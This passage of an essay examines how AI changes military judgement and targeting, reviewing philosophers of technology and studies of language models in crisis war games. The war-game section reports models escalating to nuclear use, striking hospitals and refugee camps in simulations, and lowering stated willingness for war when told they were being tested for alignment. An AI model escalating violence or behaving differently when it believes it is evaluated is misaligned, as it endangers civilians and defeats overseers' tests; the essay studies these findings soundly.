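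Johnson expects the line between machines that predict and people who judge to blur as forces come to depend on both. One reason is that value judgements begin well before anyone assigns points. In the Air Force officers' example, a fighter pilot hunting a missile launcher can attack from close range or from far away, but the list of alternatives doesn't include leaving the launcher alone. Whoever drew up that list has already made a judgement, even though listing alternatives is supposed to be the machine's job.

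Choices about data also carry values. If engineers label police stations as military when they train a model, then a rating of "90 per cent military" partly reflects their view of the police. French quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who calls decisions about which data to use and which to leave out "fundamentally moral". Thresholds carry values too. By the formula above, a force that attacks everything rated over 80 per cent behaves as if the harm of a wrong strike were four times the gain from a right one. At a threshold of 50 per cent, it behaves as if they were equal. The engineer who set the threshold may never have considered this trade-off.

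Prediction and judgement are still distinct, because we can ask whether any setting rests on a fact or a preference. The objection is stronger against the idea that a force can keep facts with the engineers and values with the commanders. DeWees and colleagues partly concede this, because they want developers to prove that their lists and estimates don't favour "wanton destruction". A commander would also need to be able to see the lists and add to them.

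### Fear, fatigue and revenge

People sometimes kill because they are frightened or exhausted, or because a friend died the day before, so human judgement does not always make a decision wiser. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He cited a 2006 American military survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

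Arkin reasoned that a robot can wait until the evidence is clear because it has no life to protect. He also argued that it feels no anger and doesn't distort evidence to fit expectations, as people on the *Vincennes* may have done. He designed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them. His standard was that the machines should do better than people, not that they should be perfect, and he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met it.

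Arkin's argument about waiting applies well to Somalia, where an uncrewed tank could have sat there until the hatches opened. But Campbell also had infantry around him, who could have died if the threat had been real, so someone would still have had to decide how much danger to accept on their behalf. The governor also depends on human judgement, because it can block a strike that would do too much harm to civilians only if somebody has defined how much is too much. Arkin's machine would apply a person's judgement steadily rather than make its own. That would still be very valuable, since tired and angry people often fail to act on values they sincerely hold.

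In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the former Ranger leader Ray Ramos (2026) describes making one of these errors. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he let them fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

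Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but should not make them. He accepts that software might have helped him by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little for them to misidentify. He would rule them out in close combat on the ground because, in his view, "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouched by a road, for example, might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

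His own mistake doesn't clearly support that conclusion. His order was reasonable given what he believed, but he was wrong about the ridge. That was a failure of prediction, where he would welcome a machine's help, and it doesn't show that a machine would have valued lives less. The case of the crouching child is also partly a problem of prediction, because the child actually intends something. Ramos believes that more data can't solve this. That may remain true of crowded streets for a long time, but it is a claim about how well machines can see, and tests could prove it wrong.

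A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people might still make worse ones. French describes software for sorting battlefield casualties that errs less often than human medics but consistently underestimates the chances of survival of one race or gender. She thinks using it would be wrong. If a force replaced 100 scattered mistakes with 60 that all fell on one ethnic group, it would make fewer mistakes but, in her view, have a serious moral problem. Deciding which mistakes are worse also requires judgement.

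### Language models in crisis games

When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020, machines in military use did little beyond prediction. A language model will also generate a recommendation on whether to strike when prompted, so researchers have been able to put models in the role of the human decision-maker.

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, tested five models by having each one play eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study found that the most escalatory model was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback, a method in which people reward the answers they prefer.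 Nearly all of that model's successors have had this training.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. People and models agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, depending on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or had the model write out the team's discussion first. In those discussions the imaginary players hardly engaged with one another, and changing their backgrounds made no real difference to what they chose. The models did poorly by Arendt's standard, because they didn't represent a range of standpoints even when the task called for it.

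Newer models reason at much greater length. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action that didn't have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models bluffed, kept track of each other's reputations and often predicted their opponents' moves well.

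The models also escalated a great deal. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. This may overstate actual use, because his scale places threats of a strategic strike above tactical use, so a side that made such a threat without using tactical weapons seems to count as well. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaces a move with a more drastic one, raised it to all-out war.

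GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Because deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, anyone who tested the model only in games without a deadline would have thought it restrained.

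A critique in War on the Rocks argues that such results show how language models behave in games but are weak evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This criticism is fair. The games may also exaggerate how strongly a model would advise against conceding in a real crisis, because they had winners and nobody died when a player refused to concede.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

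The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap could come from the different models and scenarios, or from having an opponent who retaliates. Even a low rate per answer could therefore add up to a substantial risk if staff consult a model at every turn of a long crisis.

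### Civilian targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied targeting by running 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three language models. The models could choose from 30 actions, including attacks on a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one country attacked a civilian target in 16.7 per cent of runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7 per cent with Llama 3.1.

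In each run, six countries could each take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 actions. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, under 2 per cent of that maximum. Choosing at random would have produced about 42, since five of the 30 options were attacks on civilian targets. The models mostly avoided these attacks, but mostly avoiding attacks on hospitals is not good enough. Average expected deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use sites also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison.

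*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of graduate students in four simulated crises. The models matched the students' choices in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 per cent of second-round decisions. The models' explanations focused on cooperation and stability even as their actions became more severe. The students also escalated. The study has only one student answer per decision, so it can't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. That makes it hard to judge how low 16 per cent is.

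### Weights that move

A person can quite easily push a model towards restraint. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 study with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a country sometimes has good reason to escalate. The result fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's view, since a person decided that less escalation was better and adjusted the model accordingly.

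A model's priorities can also change without anyone intending it. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found some models much less likely to recommend a launch when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. That experiment kept the history of the crisis fixed and changed only the language.

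In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (September 2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 cases ten times each. The cases covered every combination of high and low values for five features: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. He then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

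Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, falling for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because success and domestic support counted for less; there was only weak evidence that civilian deaths counted for more. The sentence contained no information about the war, but it seems to have lowered *B* in the strike formula more than it raised *H*.

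People's choices also change with how a question is framed, and Chupilkin didn't test any people, so an officer's weights might be no steadier than a model's. But a commander who relies on a model's recommendation needs to know the weights behind it, and a safety test openly labelled as one would give a misleading answer.

Models can sometimes reject the options they are given. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added to the list. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control, where all the alternatives they proposed were forms of conditional cooperation. Most of their proposals in the full sample were close to an option already listed. The researchers had also invited the models to reject the list, whereas Campbell had been ordered to fire and people were shouting at him to obey.

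## Does technology itself push war beyond human judgement?

Campbell refused to fire, although he had orders to and the men around him were frightened. Several twentieth-century thinkers feared that people who live among modern machines would become less and less likely to refuse such orders. They thought technology changes the people who use it, including what they notice and what they accept as a good reason. If they are right, putting a person in the loop protects judgement only for a while, because years of that work will change the person.

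### Corrections that come too late

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had tried to predict how wartime bombers would swerve, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people who are free to criticise a machine may still do so too late to matter.

Wiener's reason was that people steer by feedback. They act, see what happened and adjust. He compared running a machine that is too fast for its operators to having ataxia. A patient with ataxia has working muscles but falls because he can't feel where his limbs are. An officer may likewise have a working off switch but no way of knowing when to use it. Wiener also imagined a factory owner who goes bankrupt because he let his bottle factory run at full output for six months after he should have stopped it.

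The same reasoning covers a large number of slow decisions, because what counts is how many actions take place before anybody learns of a mistake:

mistakes before correction = actions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone notices

Suppose a force makes 340 strikes a day, 2 per cent of them are wrong for the same reason, and staff take ten days to find the mistake. The force will have made 68 wrong strikes by then, even if an officer spent an hour on each. If it doubles its pace, it has to find the mistake in half the time to keep the total the same. Forces don't always look for mistakes quickly. In July 2026, more than four months after the strike on the school in Minab, American leaders still hadn't ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind it.

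Wiener also expected engineers to use learning machines for "push-button war". They couldn't train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the game's scoring didn't match the country's goals, the machine's winning strategy might destroy the country.

A commander deciding whether to accept a machine's recommendation also needs to know how soon news of a mistake would arrive, and how many more strikes the force would make before then. People lose control if the machine acts faster than they can learn the results, and they can avoid this by slowing the machine or by checking results sooner.

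### The need for speed

Paul Virilio, a French theorist born in 1932, doubted that armed forces would ever choose to slow down. He lived through the German Blitzkrieg as a child, and came to believe that war and the need for speed had shaped human society more than trade and the wish for wealth had. He called the study of speed *dromology*, from the Greek word for a race.

Virilio's main historical example is the fortified city. Armitage, in *Beyond Postmodernism*, explains that Virilio attributed its disappearance to faster, more mobile weapons, which turned sieges into a war of movement. City walls had worked by keeping people in place, so they were of little use once armies could move and strike quickly.

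Virilio applied this to government in *The Administration of Fear*, a late book of interviews. According to Karatzogianni and Robinson's summary in *Virilio's Parting Song*, he argued that each side has to be faster than its adversary, so states hand executive power to "automatic responses" and lose the time they had for reflection. Virilio thus accepted much of the military case for speed, including that the fastest side gains, but he thought this was why everyone would end up worse off.

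On this view, the enemy partly sets a commander's deadline. When one side decides faster, its opponent has less time to respond. A commander may therefore have four minutes to consider a recommendation even though nobody in their own force thinks that is enough.

Virilio also held that every technology brings its own kind of accident. "To invent the sailing ship or steamer is to invent the shipwreck," he wrote, in a passage that *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) quotes at the start of its essays on military AI. One kind, which he called the "integral accident", spreads through a connected system, as in the stock market crash of 1987, when automated trading made a fall in prices worse. A similar accident could happen in a shared targeting network, where an old entry in the common database can mislead every staff that uses it, rather than the one unit that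 an old paper map might mislead.

This is useful for a commander to ask about before using a new system, but it doesn't show how often the accident will happen. Air crashes, for example, became possible with the aeroplane, but engineers have since made them rare.

### Efficiency as its own reason

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that people would give up their freedom to choose even without an enemy to pressure them, because they would always prefer the more efficient method. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used the word *technique* for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient available. The term covers machines, office procedures, propaganda and the organisation of an army, which he considered a model of technique.

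Ellul wrote that once people can measure the results of two methods, they have no more choice between them than they have over whether 4 is greater than 3. The person who picks the better method is only "a device for recording effects and results", and a machine could do the same. He argued that anyone who prefers a less efficient method for personal or moral reasons has to compete with people who don't, and will lose.

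Suppose a screen shows an officer two ways to hit a launcher by a barn, one taking 12 minutes and the other 31. An officer who picks the faster option doesn't have to explain why. One who picks the slower option because something about the nearby farmhouse seems wrong has to justify 19 extra minutes with a doubt that can't be measured. After a few months of this, officers may stop mentioning such doubts. Ellul thought the worst accusation in modern society was that someone stood in the way of efficiency, and people who call a human reviewer a bottleneck are making much the same accusation.

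His claim that those who refuse will lose is weaker. It restates the prisoner's dilemma over human review and fails in the same case, when hasty mistakes are so damaging that keeping review is the efficient method.

### Everything as stock

Efficiency means getting the most out of something, so somebody must already see that thing as a resource. In his 1954 German essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, Martin Heidegger tried to explain how people came to see the world this way. He accepted the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends, but thought it was also a way in which things appear to people. To modern people, they appear as "standing-reserve", stock kept ready for further use.

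Heidegger used the term Enframing (*Gestell* in German) for the demand to order everything as stock, ready for use. A power station on the Rhine makes the whole river appear as a supplier of water power, and an airliner on the runway appears as transport that is ready to go. An old windmill, by contrast, just turns when the wind blows. Heidegger thought that people find themselves answering this demand before they have decided anything, and that they risk becoming stock too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but he now works to meet the paper industry's demand for cellulose, whether he knows it or not.

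In his account, this way of seeing came before the machines. Physicists in the seventeenth century were already treating nature as a set of forces to calculate, more than a century before engineers built powered machinery on a large scale. If he is right, neither better machines nor better rules for using them will correct this way of seeing.

Heidegger says little about commanders, so applying this idea to targeting requires interpretation. But the Israeli military's "target bank" closely fits his description of a standing-reserve, since it holds buildings and people as stock for planners to use. A commander who receives a recommendation from such a list is likely to ask which target to strike, when and with what weapon, rather than whether the target should be on the list at all. A planner who divides the staff's working hours by the number of targets treats the reviewers as stock too.

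The idea is seriously flawed because it ignores moral differences between uses of technology, so it can't help a commander decide which of two strikes is worse. In a 1949 lecture that was an earlier version of the essay, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, wrote that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers.

### Shame before the machine

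Günther Anders, a student of Heidegger's who fled Germany in 1933, wrote about how people feel about their machines. *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, explains the idea of "Promethean shame" from his 1956 book. Engineers can improve a machine every year, but people are born with much the same abilities as their ancestors. People feel ashamed of being slow and unreliable compared with the machines they make. They then become willing to let a computer make the decision, and are relieved that they don't have to.

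According to Anders, when General Douglas MacArthur proposed steps in the Korean War that might have started a third world war, American leaders left the decision to an "electric brain", which calculated that the war would be unprofitable. Anders objected even though the calculation came out against war, because the machine could count the destruction of countries only as profit or loss. Historians usually attribute the outcome to President Truman's fear of a wider war and his quarrel with MacArthur, so the story is poor history. It still illustrates well how a commander may prefer not to make a decision himself.

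Anders also described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. He thought a person can kill thousands, picture perhaps ten of the dead, and mourn one at most. He had Hiroshima in mind, and he later exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly. Eatherly was the pilot who had reported on the weather over the city before the bomber arrived, and he was tormented by his part in the attack.

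The gap between what machines can do and what people can imagine matters for a commander because more time doesn't close it. An officer with 42 minutes for each target can imagine the people in one farmhouse, but nobody can imagine the people at 1,000 targets in a day, even if twenty reviewers between them have looked at every target. Anders's remedy was to practise stretching the imagination until it came closer to what the machines could do.

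### Losing the habit of moral judgement

Schwarz builds on Anders to argue that automated targeting wears away people's ability to act as moral agents. She argues that software can show an operator only what it can turn into data, so the operator loses sight of everything else. The screen also prompts its user to act, as a red symbol on a phone prompts its owner to open a message. People tend to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, particularly when time is short. Finally, moral reasoning is, in her view, a skill that needs practice. She quotes David Whetham, an expert on military ethics, who uses the phrase "ethical muscle memory" for the ease that comes from having worked through similar problems. Officers who mostly approve recommendations don't get this practice, so the skill fades.

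Schwarz thinks that engineers make things worse when they treat ethics as a problem to solve. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, players made almost 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Schwarz objects that a survey of preferences is not moral reasoning, though she notes that the researchers didn't want policymakers simply to follow the results. She also criticises Arkin's ethical governor, software that grants or denies permission to fire. A prototype showed the operator its decision, which two operators together could override. But the software couldn't warn them that it had mistaken a surrendering soldier for a fighter, or that somebody had set the limit on civilian deaths too high. The operators would be responsible for the attack while knowing little about what was happening on the ground.

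If she is right, a commander who approves even a sound recommendation loses a chance to work out why it is sound, and will be less prepared when a recommendation is wrong. Error counts from the system's first year would not show this.

The evidence for the steps is uneven. Much of what Schwarz says about screens comes from research on phones and video games, and she concedes that military screens have been studied too little. Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were less willing to approve strikes that software had suggested, which doesn't fit a general tendency to accept the computer's answer. It is also unclear whether officers used to get much moral practice. Bomber crews in 1943, for example, didn't deliberate about each house below them. Software that takes over dull searches could leave officers with more hard cases to think about, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect.

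Her claim that screens push people towards killing would be easy to test. A force could give half its officers a list of aircraft and munitions for each target, and the other half the same list with "wait" and "leave alone" at the top. If the second group struck much less often on the same evidence, the screen's design would be influencing the officers' decisions.

### Is the outcome fixed?

Critics accuse this tradition of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and determines how people live. Ellul is the most open to this charge. He wrote that everything technique makes available is "necessarily used", and he quoted Hitler's view that only poison gas can counter poison gas. Yet Germany had nerve gas in the Second World War and didn't use it in battle. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and in 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed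 to blind soldiers.

Explaining restraint as the efficient choice, given the fear of retaliation, would make the theory impossible to disprove, because both using a weapon and not using it would confirm it. His remark that people give up a technique only when they find a better one has the same problem.

Another problem is that his book describes technique as something that "demands", "selects" and "eliminates". In a real headquarters, generals, committees and budget offices do these things, and each could have chosen differently. For example, the Israeli high command raised its limit on civilian deaths on the afternoon of 7 October 2023, although its targeting software had presumably not changed since that morning.

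The charge fits the others less well. Heidegger wrote that the way things appear to people is "never a fate that compels", and he warned against both rebelling helplessly and pushing on blindly. Anders recommended training the imagination, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought the outcome was settled. Even Ellul said in a foreword to the American edition that his forecast would come true if people gave up their responsibility.

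A more modest claim is still defensible despite the criticism, namely that technology makes some choices easy and others hard, and that over thousands of decisions most people take the easy one. Because this claim describes a tendency, evidence can count against it.

| Claim | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener: people correct fast machines too late | Supervisors regularly stop wrong actions in time | Patriot crews failed to in 2003, but nobody has published how many false alarms they caught |
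| Virilio: rivals hand decisions to automatic systems to keep up | Rivals at war keep slower human approval for years without losing by it | True of missile defence; people still approve most other strikes |
| Ellul: people always adopt the more efficient method | A force gives up a method that works, for moral reasons alone | Fear of retaliation could also explain the best-known cases |
| Heidegger: everything appears as stock | Hard to name, since he describes a way of seeing and predicts no event | None that could settle it |
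| Anders: people defer because they feel inferior to machines | People who know a machine outperforms them still insist on deciding | Mixed: many American officers distrust AI, while "B." trusted statistics over grieving soldiers |
| Schwarz: long use weakens moral skill | Officers with years of use reason as well as officers without it | Experiments on soldiers have been too short to show it |

### The same software in different armies

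In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), the sociologist Anthony King argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for human command teams, not to replace them. He sees a larger change in organisation, as officers and technology companies come to work closely together. His account gives reasons to expect that armies with the same software will still behave differently, which would count against the idea that technology itself pushes war beyond human judgement.

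Much of the evidence supports him. The twenty soldiers who matched a cell of two thousand relied on people from at least 21 companies. In Gaza, some units treated a listing in Lavender as proof and others didn't. Before the strike on Minab, an analyst's note about the building never reached the official target database. These differences and failures came from how people had arranged their work.

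Maven could provide a better test, now that NATO and Poland have also bought it. King's account would gain support if Polish and American officers with similar targets and pressures spent very different amounts of time on each nomination and rejected very different proportions. If their practices differed at first but became alike within a few years, that would support the tradition instead. The armies would have to share their records, and researchers would have to allow for allies copying each other's procedures.

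Others answer the tradition with an old military distinction between the character of war, which changes with every new weapon, and its nature, which doesn't. Jon Lindsay, who wrote about judgement with Goldfarb, argues from the *Iliad* in an essay collected by Csernatoni and colleagues. Achilles first refuses to fight because his king insulted him, then returns in a rage because his friend is dead, and better weapons explain neither decision. Lindsay notes that a Ukrainian drone battalion is named after Achilles and that its deputy commander goes by Ajax. He expects AI to amplify such passions, and thinks the horrors of AI on the battlefield will come less from misaligned machines than from the warriors who use them.

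This is a good reply to anyone who expects software to make war rational. It would be weakened if machines fought a war in which nobody's anger, fear or political aims affected how it began, was fought or ended, but nothing like that has happened. However, it doesn't answer Schwarz or Anders, because a war can remain passionate and political while the officer who approves its strikes has less and less to decide.

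### Who gains from talk of inevitability?

Csernatoni and colleagues ask instead why people believe that AI warfare is unstoppable. They treat the belief as a myth, meaning a story that makes a choice look like a fact of nature. It serves technology companies that want contracts, investors who want growth and governments that want to lead, because nobody has to justify paying for something that seems inevitable.

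Their essays describe how the story persists despite setbacks. Marijn Hoijtink writes about armed forces that treat war as a series of experiments, as in Ukraine, whose digital minister said he wanted to make the country "the world's tech R&D lab". When an experiment fails, its supporters can say they learned something and need to run another, so failure never counts against the programme. In a separate essay, Schwarz argues that executives who predict either salvation or doom from AI gain authority over what should happen next, even though they are building it.

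This conflicts with Ellul, who thought that nobody was in charge. Maven's history partly supports both views. The programme continued after Google withdrew, and again after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. One company's refusal made little difference, as Ellul would have predicted. But each time, the government looked for a new supplier when it could have decided to stop.

Commercial interests can't be the whole explanation either. Ukrainian volunteers wrote the programs Kropyva and GIS Arta after 2014 with very little money, because artillery crews needed them. The argument from interests will look weak if armies under similar threat automate at the same rate with or without a technology industry lobbying them, and strong if spending follows the lobbying more closely than the threat.

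A story can serve somebody's interests and still be true. In her own essay, Csernatoni calls predictions that machines will surpass people speculative and scientifically unsupported. But military planning tools were improving quickly when the collection appeared, and within weeks the best one in the DASH experiments produced a far higher share of valid plans than the staff it was compared with. Critics of the myth don't need to deny this, because however capable engineers make the software, an army still decides whether to let it choose whom to kill. A commander who is told that a system is inevitable should ask whether the speaker means the software's capability or the army's decision to let it choose whom to kill.

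### What an error rate leaves out

A study of error rates counts the wrong targets on a list but doesn't explain why the list is so long. In Gaza, the list was long partly because Lavender had made it practical to pursue tens of thousands of junior militants. Even if every name had been correct, the army would still have been bombing the family homes of men it had earlier considered not worth the effort. Ellul's account of how available methods come to be used explains this better than any measure of accuracy, although people gave the orders.

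Error rates also don't measure a campaign's total harm. Suppose each of the 13,000 or so American strikes in Iran had a one-in-four chance of killing one civilian (an invented figure), and an officer judged each time that the target was worth the risk. The expected toll would be 3,250 civilians, but perhaps nobody would have considered whether the campaign was worth that many deaths. An auditor who checked every file might find no mistake. This is Anders's gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. Fast software widens it, though the bombing of cities in the 1940s shows that it can be very wide without such software.

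What counts as an error can also change. By B.'s account, this happened in Gaza when the army loosened its definition of a Hamas operative. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people on a list are not militants, which is an error rate of 10 per cent. If the army then decides that 600 of those 1,000 count as operatives because they are policemen, the rate falls to 4 per cent without any improvement in the software, and the army may now bomb those 600 people.

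## How do machines change what a soldier perceives and decides?

A night sight and a radar screen change what a soldier sees in different ways. For this reason, the American philosopher Don Ihde thought Heidegger and Ellul were wrong to write about technology as a single thing. He studied particular devices in use, and other philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists have done the same.

An invented example makes their ideas easier to compare. A major sits at a desk far from the fighting. Her screen shows a two-storey building from above, outlined in yellow and labelled "drone workshop" with a confidence score of 87 per cent. The software applied the label because vans come before dawn, people work there all night and the roof is warm. The building could be where the enemy arms its drones, or it could be a bakery.

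### Ihde's four relations

Ihde's background was in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes how things appear to people in experience. He argued that devices often come between people and the world and change how the world appears to them. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), he distinguished four ways people relate to devices.

In an *embodiment* relation, a person perceives the world through a device and stops noticing the device. Ihde wrote this as (human – technology) → world. A soldier with a night sight sees a man beside a wall, not a green picture of a man. The sight lets the soldier see in the dark, but typical night-vision goggles show only about 40 degrees of the scene, so the soldier may miss somebody standing just outside that view. The major relates to the drone's camera in much the same way. After an hour, she feels that she is looking at the building itself.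 She can count the vans from miles away, but she can't see the shop sign, which faces the street, or smell the bread.

A radar operator reads a symbol that stands for an aircraft, rather than seeing the aircraft itself, and needs training to read it. Ihde called this a *hermeneutic* relation, from the Greek word for interpreting, and wrote it as human → (technology – world). The major reads the label "workshop" and its score of 87 per cent in the same way. If the engineers calibrated the score properly, 87 out of every 100 buildings with this score turn out to be workshops, but a tired reader may think somebody has checked 87 per cent of the evidence. The score also draws attention to the building's likeness to a workshop and leaves out what else it might be. The software may have rated "bakery" at 9 per cent, but the screen has no space for a second label.

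People can also treat a machine as if it were another agent, and pay less attention to the world beyond it. Ihde called this an *alterity* relation. A missile crew does this when they talk about what their battery "wants" to do. Suppose the major types "Why a workshop?" and a language model replies in fluent English about vans and heat. She can now question the label, which helps. But she is examining the software's answer instead of the building, and the model may have generated those reasons without access to the calculation that produced the label.

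In a *background* relation, nobody pays attention to the device. Such devices create the setting in which people have their experiences (Braga, 2024). Ships' officers work with a lot of automation of this kind. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the officers hadn't noticed that the system was now estimating the position from speed and heading. *On Your Watch*, a study of the accident, argues that automation creates new ways to go wrong and delays the discovery of errors. The major's background includes a program that sorted last night's video. If it filed a clip of men unloading flour under "no military interest", she won't know to ask for it.

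On Ihde's account, the major still decides, but each relation changes what she decides about. He also stressed that a device has several possible uses, though not unlimited ones, and called this multistability. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* (Rosenberger, 2024) gives the example of a pen, which people can use to write or to stab. A unit could likewise treat 87 per cent as a reason to look harder or as permission to strike, and with practice either use would come to seem obvious. Israeli units differed similarly over what a listing in Lavender meant.

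Ihde explains less about why a unit settles on one use of a device. *Missing Ihde* objects that he overlooks the surroundings that shape how devices affect people. For example, a commander who demands twenty targets by noon changes what the score means to the major, even though the software stays the same.

### Choices that come with the device

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended Ihde's work from perception to morality. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. Because a scan can reveal abnormalities, it presents the fetus as a possible patient. It can also leave parents with a decision about abortion they would not otherwise have faced, and even refusing the scan becomes a choice. In Rosenberger's summary, Verbeek holds that devices affect which options people have, who has moral authority and which decisions people must make.

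Now that the software has flagged the building, leaving it alone has become a decision that the major may have to defend if a drone from there kills somebody tomorrow. The screen also narrows the problem. She began by wondering how to protect a supply convoy from drones, perhaps by jamming them or changing the route, and now she is wondering whether a score of 87 is enough.

Rosenberger describes a similar effect in North American schools where children dissect frogs. Because dissection is the standard lesson, teachers treat a computer simulation as a mere alternative, and a child who doesn't want to cut up a frog has to become a conscientious objector. If approval is the standard response to a nomination, an officer who wants to wait for daylight likewise has to object to the standard practice.

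Verbeek thinks that people and technology shape each other, so neither is fully in control. He therefore wants ethicists to work with designers. Ritter (2024) explains in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* that Verbeek asks people to "accompany" technologies and improve them, instead of only protecting themselves from harm. For the major's screen, this might mean that a military lawyer helps decide what appears next to the score.

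New tools clearly create new choices, but it is much harder to tell how much a tool influences any one choice. Verbeek's theory gives no way to predict how many more buildings the major would strike with the screen than without it.

### The major and the screen as one actor

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour argues that a person holding a gun becomes part of a new joint actor, a "citizen-gun", which does the shooting and may have a goal that neither part had before. An angry man may only want to injure somebody, but with a gun in his hand he may want to kill. The gun has changed too, because it is no longer lying in a drawer. Latour therefore rejects both the gun-control slogan that guns kill people, which makes the gun the cause, and the National Rifle Association's reply that people kill people, which makes it a neutral tool. He uses the word *actant*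 for anything, human or not, that contributes to an action.

The major wanted to protect a convoy. Engineers built the software to rank buildings by how much they look like workshops. Together, the major and the software may end up serving a third goal that nobody chose, which is to clear the list by six o'clock.

Latour considers even the pair too small a unit. He writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," because a flight also takes airfields, mechanics and fuel. A strike on the building would similarly depend on the drone's crew, a satellite link, the workers who labelled the training images and the engineer who set the threshold for an alert. Most of the time people treat all this as a "black box" and forget that it has parts. Latour's example is an overhead projector that nobody thinks about until it breaks down during a lecture and repairers gather round it. If the missile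 hits a bakery, investigators will want to know who worked on the label, but nobody has much reason to ask while the strikes seem to succeed.

Designers can learn most from Latour's account of speed bumps. Drivers who obey a road sign slow down to avoid endangering students, but at a speed bump they slow down to protect their car's suspension. The head of the university, watching from her window, sees slow cars either way. Suppose engineers lock the "approve" button for 60 seconds whenever a targeted building is close to homes. A general who looks at the records will see that officers take a minute over such targets, but not whether they spend it thinking about the families next door or answering email.

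Ritter notes that Ihde's followers keep the distinction between human subjects and objects, which Latour gives up. A weakness of Latour's theory as an explanation is that it predicts that people with a device will act differently from people without one, but not how. The theory fits the wariness of software that *Black Box Warfare* reports among Israeli personnel, but it would have fitted the opposite result equally well.

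### How a ship's crew finds its position

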